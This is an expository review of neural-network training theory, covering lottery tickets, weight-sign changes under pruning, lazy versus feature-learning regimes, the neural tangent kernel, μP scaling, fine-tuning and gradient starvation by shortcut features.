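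To see what was missing, the researchers tried to reconstruct each of the wide network's final-layer features as a weighted sum of the narrow networks' features. A second ResNet-18 trained from a different initialization left about 5% of the variation unexplained on new images. Four half-width networks did just as well, leaving 4%, while the 254 narrowest networks together left 18%. Adding the unexplained part to the narrow networks' features made a classifier more accurate, but giving the wide network the features that only the narrow ones had learned brought no improvement.

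Before training, the narrow networks had no such deficit. Their random features could jointly reconstruct those of the wide network, however narrow the networks were. The deficit therefore arose during training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wide network does better because it starts with a larger supply of features.

Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this could happen. Each input contains five signs, s₁ to s₅, each +1 or −1, along with some noise, and the correct label is the sign of

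s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅.

A network that detects only s₁ is already right 75% of the time. Detecting s₃ and s₄ without s₅ gives no improvement over guessing, because the product could still be either sign. A unit that responds to s₃ therefore gets useful gradients only if the same network also has units for s₄ and s₅. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so it keeps weakening the unit. Once the unit stops responding to s₃, it is unlikely to start again.

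Networks with 100 units in the first layer had at most a few units for each sign at the start, and they lost those for s₃, s₄ and s₅. They averaged 74% on new examples. None of the 300 networks in the joined group learned the product, and joining them after training could not recover features that all of them had lost. A single network with 30,000 first-layer units reached 100%.

In this task, width preserved useful initial features until the network could combine them, but it did not help the network remove bad ones. The comparison rules out treating a wide network as a collection of narrow ones trained side by side. Other forms of the conjecture could still be true, because a winning ticket is a sparse pattern of connections running through wide layers rather than a narrow network.

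### Where width does act as a search

The lottery explanation works better when a ticket is a single neuron. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman et al., 2023) studied tasks in which only a few of many inputs determine the label, and found that wider networks needed fewer examples. The paper describes width as a parallel search that makes "lottery ticket" neurons, whose initial weights happen to suit the relevant inputs, more likely.

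*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case simple enough to calculate. The inputs form four clusters in a high-dimensional space. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin belong to one class, and two others, along a perpendicular direction, to the other. A two-layer network needs at least one unit pointing at each cluster, so four units are the minimum. If two units in a four-unit network settle on the same cluster, some other cluster has none.

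In the limit without noise, and with no adjustable thresholds, the initial weights decide the outcome. A unit's outgoing weight determines which class it can help identify, and its initial direction determines which of that class's two clusters it turns toward. With four units, the chance that two outgoing weights are positive and two negative is 6/16. The chance that both pairs then split between their two clusters is ½ × ½, so the probability of a good ending is 3/32, or about 9%. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) reports 500 SGD runs from random starts, in which the shares of good and bad endings matched the predicted 3/32 and 29/32.

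The same reasoning extends to wider networks. If each of K units independently lands on one of the four clusters with equal probability, the chance of covering all four is

1 − 4(¾)ᴷ + 6(½)ᴷ − 4(¼)ᴷ.

This gives a success probability of 3/32 for four units, 62% for eight, 78% for ten and 99% for twenty. Each extra unit is another chance to succeed here, but the gain comes from the number of units rather than the number of subnetworks. An eight-unit network contains 70 four-unit subnetworks. If each had an independent chance of success, the network would fail 0.1% of the time, but the formula gives a failure rate of 38%.

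The cluster task also shows that width can help without unlearning. In this noiseless setting, a network that starts with badly distributed units never recovers. A wide network succeeds because it is less likely to start that way, so in the terms of the X-ray example, it never depends on a bad feature. When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues added noise and adjustable thresholds, wider networks still reached lower error, until the clusters overlapped too much for any network to separate them.

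They also found that showing a network easier examples first, with the clusters further apart, could partly substitute for width. At moderate noise levels, this made a four-unit network more likely to cover all four clusters. At low noise levels, it made coverage slightly worse. A little noise can move a network out of a bad arrangement, but the easy examples fixed it in the nearest one. In sufficiently wide networks, the order of the examples stopped mattering.

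It is uncertain how far these results extend. Martinelli and colleagues point out that analyses of this type rely on conditions that let units learn almost independently, such as inputs that do not overlap. One of their examples is Pinson's 2026 paper *It's Not a Lottery, It's a Race*, which describes units racing to learn a feature first. It assumes that initial weights are very small and that each unit responds to a fixed set of examples.

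### Changing a bad sign

So far, the initial weights have been either lucky or unlucky. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding*, give an example in which extra weights let training correct an unlucky one. They begin with a single ReLU unit that has a single input,

f(x) = aσ(wx),

and a target of σ(x), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The unit fits the target if w is positive and aw = 1. Suppose a and w start with equal magnitudes. In each update, a changes in proportion to (f(x) − y)σ(wx) and w in proportion to (f(x) − y)ax. Multiplying the change in a by a, and the change in w by w, gives the same quantity, so with very small steps a² and w² stay equal throughout training. What happens next depends on the two initial signs:

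- If a and w are both positive, the unit responds to positive inputs with a positive output. Training adjusts both weights until aw = 1.
- If w is negative, the unit responds only to negative inputs, for which the target is zero. Training shrinks its output toward zero, and the unit never responds to a positive input. This happens whatever the sign of a.
- If a is negative and w is positive, the unit responds to the right inputs with the wrong sign. Training pushes a up toward zero and w down toward zero. Because their magnitudes stay equal, they approach zero together, and a never becomes positive.

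Only one of the four sign combinations works, so a random start fails with probability 3/4.

The unit may instead have several inputs, x₁ to x_d, while the target still depends only on x₁. If w₁ is negative, the other incoming weights make the unit respond to some examples in which x₁ is positive, and these examples can pull w₁ upward. The other weights can also keep the unit active while w₁ passes through zero, whereas a unit with one input responds to nothing when its weight is zero, so the gradient vanishes. The irrelevant weights then fade, and pruning can remove them.

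The outgoing weight, a, does not benefit in this way. Its square stays equal to the sum of the squares of the incoming weights, so a could reach zero only if every incoming weight did too. Gadhikar and Burkholz prove that a cannot change sign if the inputs are Gaussian, the targets have no noise and the initial weights are not too large.

The result after pruning depends on the procedure. Iterative magnitude pruning resets w₁ to its original value, so a w₁ that started negative becomes negative again, and no other inputs remain to correct it. The failure rate is again 3/4. Learning rate rewinding instead keeps the trained weights, including the corrected w₁, and restarts only the learning rate schedule. It fails only when a was initialized negative, which has probability 1/2. Simulations with ten inputs and slightly noisy targets agreed with both predictions.

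Training erases a bad initial weight here, since the wrong sign is gone by the end. But the extra capacity comes from adding inputs to one unit, not from adding units. In a deeper network, widening a layer does both, because each added unit is also an input to the units in the next layer. The one-unit proof doesn't cover that case.

*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sign-In, a method that can fix the outgoing sign instead. It replaces every weight θ with a product of two trainable numbers, m and w, that satisfy m² − w² = β. The weight then moves at its ordinary speed multiplied by √(θ² + β). If β is larger for the outgoing weight than for the incoming one, the outgoing weight moves faster, so it can reach zero while the incoming weight is still positive and then continue to the correct sign. In practice, noise and weight decay shrink β, so the method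 resets it at regular intervals.

Extra inputs and Sign-In solve different cases:

| Initial signs | One input | Extra inputs, then prune and continue | One input with Sign-In | Extra inputs with Sign-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a positive, w₁ positive | Learns | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| a positive, w₁ negative | Fails | Learns | Fails | Learns |
| a negative, w₁ positive | Fails | Fails | Learns | Learns |
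| a negative, w₁ negative | Fails | Fails | Fails | Learns |

The last column comes from simulations. With five inputs and a negative initial a, ordinary gradient descent never recovered the correct outgoing sign, and Sign-In always did. The researchers also prove that when there is only one input, no continuous reparameterization can correct the sign of a negative w, because w would still have to pass through the point where the gradient vanishes. At least in this example, extra inputs help in a way that reparameterizing the one-input network cannot.

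### Signs in image classifiers

Gadhikar and Burkholz looked for the same pattern in ResNets trained on small photographs. Learning rate rewinding changed weight signs mainly in the early rounds of pruning, when most weights remained, and the signs then stayed largely stable. When iterative pruning rewound the weights instead, many signs flipped back and forth from round to round.

They also flipped 30% of the signs in each layer at random after removing only 20% of the weights. Both pruning methods returned to their normal accuracy in later rounds on CIFAR-10, but neither fully recovered on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. In another test, they flipped 80% of the signs after removing 83% of the weights. Learning rate rewinding still recovered on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it initially lost more accuracy than the other method and took several more rounds to return to normal.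 The researchers suggest that too few spare weights remained. That fits the hypothesis about early structure, but the later test also flipped a much larger share of the signs, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the missing weights.

In the largest experiment, Gadhikar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. They used three methods that draw on the full network but end with 10% of its weights. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training a sparse subset. STR starts with all the weights and gradually forces small ones to zero. RiGL trains a sparse network but uses gradients for the missing connections to decide which ones to restore.

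With all three methods, about half of the surviving weights ended with a different sign from the one they started with, roughly as expected if the initial sign had no influence on the final one. Most of the changes came in the first ten passes through the data. When the researchers trained the same masks from a new random start, many signs kept changing after the tenth pass.

To find out what the full network had contributed, they started new sparse networks with the learned mask and only part of the learned weights. The entries are accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

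| How the 90% sparse network got its weights | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original method | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned mask, final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned mask, signs from pass 10, random magnitudes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Learned mask, final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Learned mask, random start | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

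The learned signs recovered all of the accuracy, while the learned magnitudes added at most half a percentage point over random initialization. The mask alone helped surprisingly little. A network with the same sparsity but randomly chosen connections reached 71.56% accuracy, slightly higher than a network with the AC/DC mask and random weights.

These results fit poorly with the idea that a large network succeeds by finding weights that were already right. Training with access to the full network changed the signs of half the weights it kept, and a sparse network needed those new signs to do well. However, the sign changes did not necessarily correct mistakes, because many combinations of signs might work equally well, each with its own mask. The experiment shows only that the learned mask depends on the learned signs. It also compares dense and sparse training at a fixed width, so it measures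 the value of spare connections more directly than the value of spare units.

Sign-In, which helps a sparse network change the signs of its weights without any dense training, closed only a small part of the gap with AC/DC. On ResNet-50 with randomly chosen connections and 90% sparsity, it raised accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%, while AC/DC averaged 74.75% over repeated runs. Adding Sign-In to AC/DC at that sparsity made no difference.

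## When does a wide network keep its initial features?

The explanations so far assume that training can change a unit's incoming weights enough to give it a new feature, but this assumption can fail in very wide networks. Under some choices of scaling, each unit changes less as the network gets wider, and an extremely wide network fits its training data using almost exactly the random features it started with. Such a network can't replace bad initial features and doesn't need to in order to fit the data. This is the main complication for the hypothesis that width helps networks unlearn a bad start.

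### How far each weight moves

Take the two-layer network again, but put an explicit factor in front of the sum:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), with all the weights initially of size about 1.

The m terms start with random signs, so they largely cancel and their sum is about √m. The factor 1/√m then gives an initial output of about 1. One gradient step on an example with error e changes the incoming weights of an active unit by

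−η e (1/√m) a_j x.

If the learning rate η doesn't depend on the width m, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, or about 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000.

The output can still change substantially because these small movements add up. Every active unit moves in the direction that reduces the error, so m units each change their term by about 1/√m with the same sign. After multiplying by the 1/√m factor in front of the sum, the total change in the output is about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1.

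Now replace the factor 1/√m with 1/m. The gradient for each weight shrinks to order 1/m, so we multiply the learning rate by m to compensate. Each weight then moves by an amount of order 1, however wide the network is. This is called the mean-field scaling, because in the limit each unit responds to the average behavior of all the others. At width 10,000, the two scalings compare as follows:

| | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m, learning rate multiplied by m |
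|---|---|---|
| Size of the initial output | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

### The linearized network and its kernel

When the weights barely move, a first-order approximation describes the whole of training. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their initial values. The linearized network is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

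where f₀ is the initial network and ∇f₀(x) lists how sensitive its output on x is to each weight. These sensitivities act as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how to combine them. With a smooth σ and the factor 1/√m, the first neglected term is about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m)² = 1/√m, so the approximation improves with width. Training that follows the linearized network closely from start to finish is called lazy training.

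In this regime, a gradient step on an example x′ with correct answer y′ changes the output on any other input x by

−η K(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much training on one input affects the output on another. For the two-layer network,

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ [σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) x·x′].

The neural tangent kernel is an average over units, so two random initializations of a network of width m give kernels that differ by only about 1/√m. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that, at infinite width, it is the same for every random draw and stays constant during training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists infinite width, infinitely small learning rates and unlimited training time among the theory's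 conditions.

With a squared loss, the linearized network's training loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima, and gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the features are rich enough. A wide network can therefore train successfully without the escape directions that unit splitting creates.

### Output scale matters more than width

Width is only one way to make training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and we multiply it by a large constant c. To raise the scaled output by 1, the original output has to rise by only 1/c, so the weights need to move only about 1/c as far. They summarize this with the ratio

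κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖²,

where ∇²f₀ measures how quickly the sensitivities change as the weights move. Training is lazy when κ is small. Multiplying the output by c multiplies the second factor by c and the denominator by c², so κ falls in proportion to 1/c. For a two-layer network with a factor s in front of the sum, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). With s = 1/√m, this shrinks to zero as width grows. With s = 1/m, it does not.

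Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings on student networks that learned from a three-unit teacher with 100 inputs. With the factor 1/√m, training became lazy as the students got wider and they generalized worse, while with 1/m their error on new examples stayed close to zero. In another test, they held the width at 50 and made the initial weights larger, which also made training lazy. Error on new examples rose until it leveled off at exactly the linearized network's error.

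### How the initial scale selects a solution

The effect of scale is easiest to see in a model with no hidden features at all. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear function with two weights per input:

f(x) = Σ β_i x_i, where β_i = p_i² − q_i².

Every weight starts at the same value α, so every coefficient β_i starts at zero. The gradient of p_i is proportional to p_i itself, and likewise for q_i, so training multiplies one and divides the other by the same factor. If that factor is exp(s_i), then

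β_i = α²(exp(2s_i) − exp(−2s_i)).

With a large α, a tiny s_i is enough to fit the data, and β_i grows in proportion to s_i. With a small α, s_i has to become large, so β_i grows exponentially with s_i, and the coefficients with the strongest gradients become much larger than the rest. Woodworth and colleagues prove that large α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while small α leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few inputs.

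Suppose there is one training example, x = (2, 1) with y = 2, and the target depends only on the first input, so the right coefficients are (1, 0). Any pair with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits the example. Solving the formula above gives the middle column of this table. The last column shows the result when the second input's weights start three times as large, a bad start for this target.

| Initial scale α | Coefficients from an even start | Coefficients from the bad start |
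|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | (0.31, 1.38) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | (0.64, 0.71) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.01) | (0.96, 0.09) |

The initial imbalance leaves the model depending mostly on the wrong input when α = 1, but hardly matters when α = 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues find more generally that the relative sizes of the initial weights affect the solution when α is large, and that this effect disappears as α goes to zero.

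The choice of solution also determines how much data the model needs. If only r of d inputs matter, a model with a small initial scale needs on the order of r log d examples, while one with a large initial scale needs on the order of d. For 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Training starts slowly from small initial weights, however, because they are near the saddle at zero. In this two-weight model, α may also have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse solution, though deeper versions need much less extreme values. In experiments on deep networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations lie right at the edge of the lazy regime, which they suggest is a good compromise between generalization and training speed.

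In a two-layer linear network of width k whose initial output has size σ, the training regime depends on σ√k. Training becomes lazy as this product grows and moves toward the opposite limit as it shrinks. A network 100 times wider therefore needs an initial output 10 times smaller to stay in the same regime.

### Keeping feature change constant as width grows

In deeper networks, each layer needs its own scaling. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified how initial weights and learning rates can depend on width. They proved that, for a broad class of networks, any scaling that keeps training stable and lets the output change leads to exactly one of two limits. Either the features change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, or the network follows a fixed kernel.

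The usual scaling leads to the kernel. Its output weights start at about 1/√n, where n is the width, and the learning rate must shrink like 1/n or the output blows up after one step. The features then move by only about 1/√n. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update parameterization, or μP, which changes every layer as much as stability allows. For ordinary SGD, the two scalings are:

| Layer | Usual scaling: initial weights, learning rate | μP: initial weights, learning rate |
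|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1/n | 1, n |
| Middle | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/√n, 1 |
| Output | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/n, 1/n |
| Resulting change in the last hidden features | 1/√n | 1 |

In a middle layer under μP, the error signal reaches each unit through output weights of size 1/n, so each weight in the layer changes by about 1/n. A unit has n incoming weights, and their changes add up to a change of about 1 in its response.

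Yang and Hu also proved that in any infinite-width limit with feature learning, the network's initial output is zero on every input, so the network never depends on a random initial function. Its features still start out random, but training can change them.

Yang and Hu's results concern the limit of infinite width, and an ordinary network of practical size does learn features under the usual scaling. The limit still shows why lazy training cannot explain deep learning in general. If features never change, training a new classifier on a pretrained network's features is no better than training it on random features. Yang and Hu checked this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the representations of US cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, the two groups separated as width increased,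 and the infinitely wide network outperformed all the finite ones.

Developers of large models mostly use μP to save on expensive tuning runs. It keeps each layer's relative change the same at every width, so the best learning rate for a small network should also suit a large one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that μP is used extensively in dense models, which use all their weights on every input, and experimentally in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. *Summer-22B* (2026) reports that the best learning rates for video models carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends μP's rules to grouped-query attention, a variant of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different words.

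Learning rate transfer is not always reliable. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, it works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found clear instability when moving a learning rate to large networks for physics calculations. μP also doesn't directly cover larger datasets. A common alternative, described in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), is to fit a formula to the best learning rates at several scales. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a paper from the same year with the first proof of transfer across widths, which covers only linear networks. Successful transfer suggests that networks of different widths train in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how much bad early structure they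 replace.

### Averaging out a bad start or replacing it

A wide network can make bad initial features harmless in two ways. If training is lazy, the features stay, but there are so many that the quirks of individual units average out. If the network learns features, training can turn the units toward something more useful. Tsikouras and colleagues prove, for example, that units with small enough initial weights all align with the target.

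Averaging over many units corrects only for unlucky individual draws. If the distribution of initial weights suits the task poorly, adding width reproduces the same poorly suited kernel more exactly. Width also doesn't remove the initial output f₀, which stays at about size 1 under the 1/√m scaling. Training corrects it on the training examples, but some of it generally remains on new inputs. A simple remedy is to initialize units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, which makes the initial output exactly zero. Chizat and colleagues used this in several of their experiments.

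A lazy network can still outweigh a bad feature, since small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in the output. But it cannot erase the feature by making the units that encode it respond to something else. If real networks performed best in the lazy regime, the benefit of width could not come from replacing features.

The measurements suggest otherwise. Chizat and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, after making a ResNet seven times wider and a VGG-11 eight times wider, and compared ordinary training with an almost perfectly lazy version:

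| Network and training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The ResNet's 34-point gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy networks didn't fit their training images, although they had enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the loss curved so unevenly that gradient descent made very slow progress in some directions. They also cite other methods that don't learn their features, which reached 82.3% and 84.2% without the usual artificial variations of the training images. The best of these was about 7 points behind the ordinary ResNet. Learning features helped, but much of the 34-point gap came from the particular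 fixed features and the difficulty of training on them.

These experiments make it unlikely that averaging over random features explains why wide networks perform so well. They cannot show whether ordinary training did better by correcting early mistakes or by adding useful features, because none of them deleted a bad feature from an early copy of the network.

### When training loses good features

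A network's regime can also change during training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a wide two-layer network trained on targets that depended on a single direction in the input, plus noise. The network multiplied the sum over its neurons by 1/m, and its outgoing weights started either at about √m, which makes early training lazy, or at about 1, the mean-field scaling. They scaled time so that the mean-field network learns its first features at times of about 1.

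The lazy network first learns roughly the best linear approximation to the target. It does this at times of about 1/m, when its incoming weights have moved by only about 1/√m. At times of about 1, its incoming weights move substantially, but at right angles to the relevant direction. Training error falls as the network fits the rest of the training data, including noise, while error on new examples stays the same. Large weight movements therefore don't prove that a network has learned useful features.

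From the mean-field start, the units turn toward the relevant direction at times of about 1, and errors on training and new examples fall together. In the simplest case, the error on new examples reaches the lowest value that the noise allows. The outgoing weights then keep growing slowly. At times of about m, they reach a size of about √m, large enough for the network to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, the units turn away from the relevant direction, and error on new examples rises to that of a kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". (Some researchers describe grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, as a move the other way, from lazy training to feature learning.)

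Here, training removes useful features because doing so helps the network fit noise, so the capacity to replace features doesn't guarantee improvement. Greater width delays this harmful phase, which starts at a time proportional to m. A developer who stops training before then keeps the good features. In the lecture slides *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, Montanari (2025) recommends combining a mean-field start with early stopping, and notes that lazy starts are popular among practitioners.

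The detailed picture relies on an approximation that replaces the network's errors with random Gaussian functions. Simulations of real two-layer networks with up to 512 units closely matched the approximation. A separate proof that doesn't use it gives a much weaker guarantee, showing only that overfitting cannot begin before a time of about m^(1/4). The analysis also assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the width, so it doesn't describe networks that grow while the dataset stays the same size.

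### Is fine-tuning lazy?

A language model has to learn features during pretraining, but fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower task, might still be lazy relative to the pretrained weights. It would then leave the pretrained features almost unchanged and alter only how they combine to produce the output.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave an early argument for why a network could keep its initial features. Weight updates are proportional to the error, so if a model can already nearly do the task, its weights need to change very little. A model is more likely to have this head start if the task resembles pretraining. RoBERTa, the model they used, had learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so they could classify a movie review by adding "It was" and a blank, and comparing the probabilities of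 "great" and "terrible".

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" describes fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. It tested whether a fixed kernel computed from the pretrained model did nearly as well as fine-tuning, whether the linearized model captured at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel changed little during fine-tuning. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the tasks, and 8 met all three criteria. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the added prompt was just a colon, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%.

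The kernel's performance depended heavily on using a prompt. On tasks where the kernel was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind when the researchers trained a new classifier on top of the model instead. They also counted a linearized model as a success even if it missed almost half of the improvement, so "lazy" here has a looser meaning than in the theory of infinitely wide networks.

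More recent work often assumes or imposes lazy training. *LARK* (2026), which selects reasoning examples for training smaller language models, assumes lazy fine-tuning in one of its proofs. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also uses the linear approximation, citing earlier experiments as support. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) aims to extend the kernel theory from random starting weights to pretrained ones, again in the limit of infinite width.

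Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead added a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. They proved bounds on how far the fine-tuned model can then depart from its linearized version. They tested this mainly on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each selected weight matrix and leaves the original matrix fixed. On a sentiment task, a fairly strong penalty reduced weight movement from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gap between the model's outputs and those of its linearized version fell from 2.79 to 2.30.

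Weaker penalties on the same task made that gap larger than with no penalty, up to 3.40, even though the weights moved less. Staying close to the pretrained weights is therefore not a reliable sign that training is linear. The experiment shows that developers can make fine-tuning lazier with little loss of accuracy, but not that it is lazy by default.

If fine-tuning is lazy, a model could stop showing an unwanted behavior while keeping nearly all the features that produced it. The best direct evidence for lazy fine-tuning comes from a small model and simple classification tasks, often with only a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning is least likely to be lazy when the pretrained model does badly on the new task, because large errors move the weights further.

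## How does a feature learned first hold back later ones, and does width help?

A network that fits all its training examples with a shortcut has no errors left to learn from, so the features it learns first can determine which others it learns. These early features are usually simple. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that, early in training, a two-layer network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

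The proof uses the neural tangent kernel. Two typical inputs with many components are nearly perpendicular, and over this narrow range of angles the kernel is almost linear in x·x′, like the kernel of a linear model. The theorem holds for any labels and requires only somewhat more units than input components, for instance about 2,000 units for 1,000 components if we ignore constant factors. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in every direction, the network resembles the linear model until the linear model has almost converged. The network can then leave the lazy regime and learn something more complex. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with deeper and convolutional networks.

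Features can compete even in a linear model. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for when a shortcut dominates. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a core feature β_c y that always predicts the label correctly, and a shortcut β_s a, where a equals y except on a share λ of the examples. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature, which is β_c for the core feature and β_s(1 − 2λ) for the shortcut. The shortcut dominates if its average is larger. With 5% exceptions, this happens when β_s is more than about 11% larger than β_c.

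Researchers call the preference for simple functions simplicity bias. It can do lasting harm because the feature the network learns first slows its learning of the harder one.

### How one feature starves another

Classifiers often train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−γ)), where γ = y f(x) is the margin. Write θ for all the weights together. One example then changes them like this:

θ ← θ + η ψ(−γ) y ∇f(x), where ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

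The factor ψ(−γ) scales the example's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It depends only on the margin, not on which feature produced it. An easy feature that raises the margin on most examples therefore removes most of the gradient for every other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

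To see how strong the effect can be, suppose every training example contains a core feature of strength 1 and a shortcut of strength 3, and both always match the label. A linear model starts from zero, and time t is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate. The margin then follows

γ + e^γ − 1 = St,

where S is the sum of the squared strengths, so it is 1 for the core feature alone and 10 for both. By t = 10, the core feature contributes 2.18 to the margin if it is the only feature. Next to the shortcut it contributes only 0.46, and the shortcut contributes 4.11. On a new example where the shortcut misleads, the margin is 0.46 − 4.11 = −3.65, and the model is confidently wrong. The core feature does keep growing, but it would not reach 2.18 until t is nearly 300 million.

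Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define this idea formally. They linearize a network around its initial weights and break its response to the data into independent directions, which serve as the features. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur in overlapping sets of examples. The proof takes the limit of infinite width, so a shortage of units cannot be the cause.

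They also demonstrated starvation in a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, a switch to Adam and changes to the architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

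Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the outputs, (ρ/2) f(x)², where ρ sets its strength. Very large margins now increase the total loss, so the network can no longer keep lowering it by becoming more confident in the dominant feature. They prove that the penalty removes the coupling in the linearized network, because each example's influence on the solution no longer depends on the other examples.

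They tested the penalty on handwritten digits colored red or green. The color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that recognized every digit correctly would score 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% for a network trained on gray images.

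The penalized network had still learned the color. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the misleading color, both networks got 9.4% right, but the penalized one was less confident. With the digits restored, their shapes outweighed the color. In terms of the X-ray example, the network still had the bad feature but had learned enough other features to outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues regard this as the right goal. They describe a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but a network that follows them gets every move right, so it has no errors to learn chess from.

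The penalty also helped on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune. For the colored digits, the researchers tuned the method using the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut couldn't do. They also note that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because neglecting the weaker ones helps prevent overfitting.

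### A shortcut beside a harder target

The linearized theory keeps the network's features fixed, so it doesn't show whether a network that can change its features would escape this effect. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a two-layer ReLU network with the 1/m scaling, which lets features change at any width. Both layers train together, on new examples at every step.

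Each input is a list of d signs, +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two signs differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither sign predicts the label by itself, and no linear function of the two does better than guessing. The third sign, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label on most examples and is the opposite of the label on the minority, which makes up a share λ of the examples. The other signs are noise.

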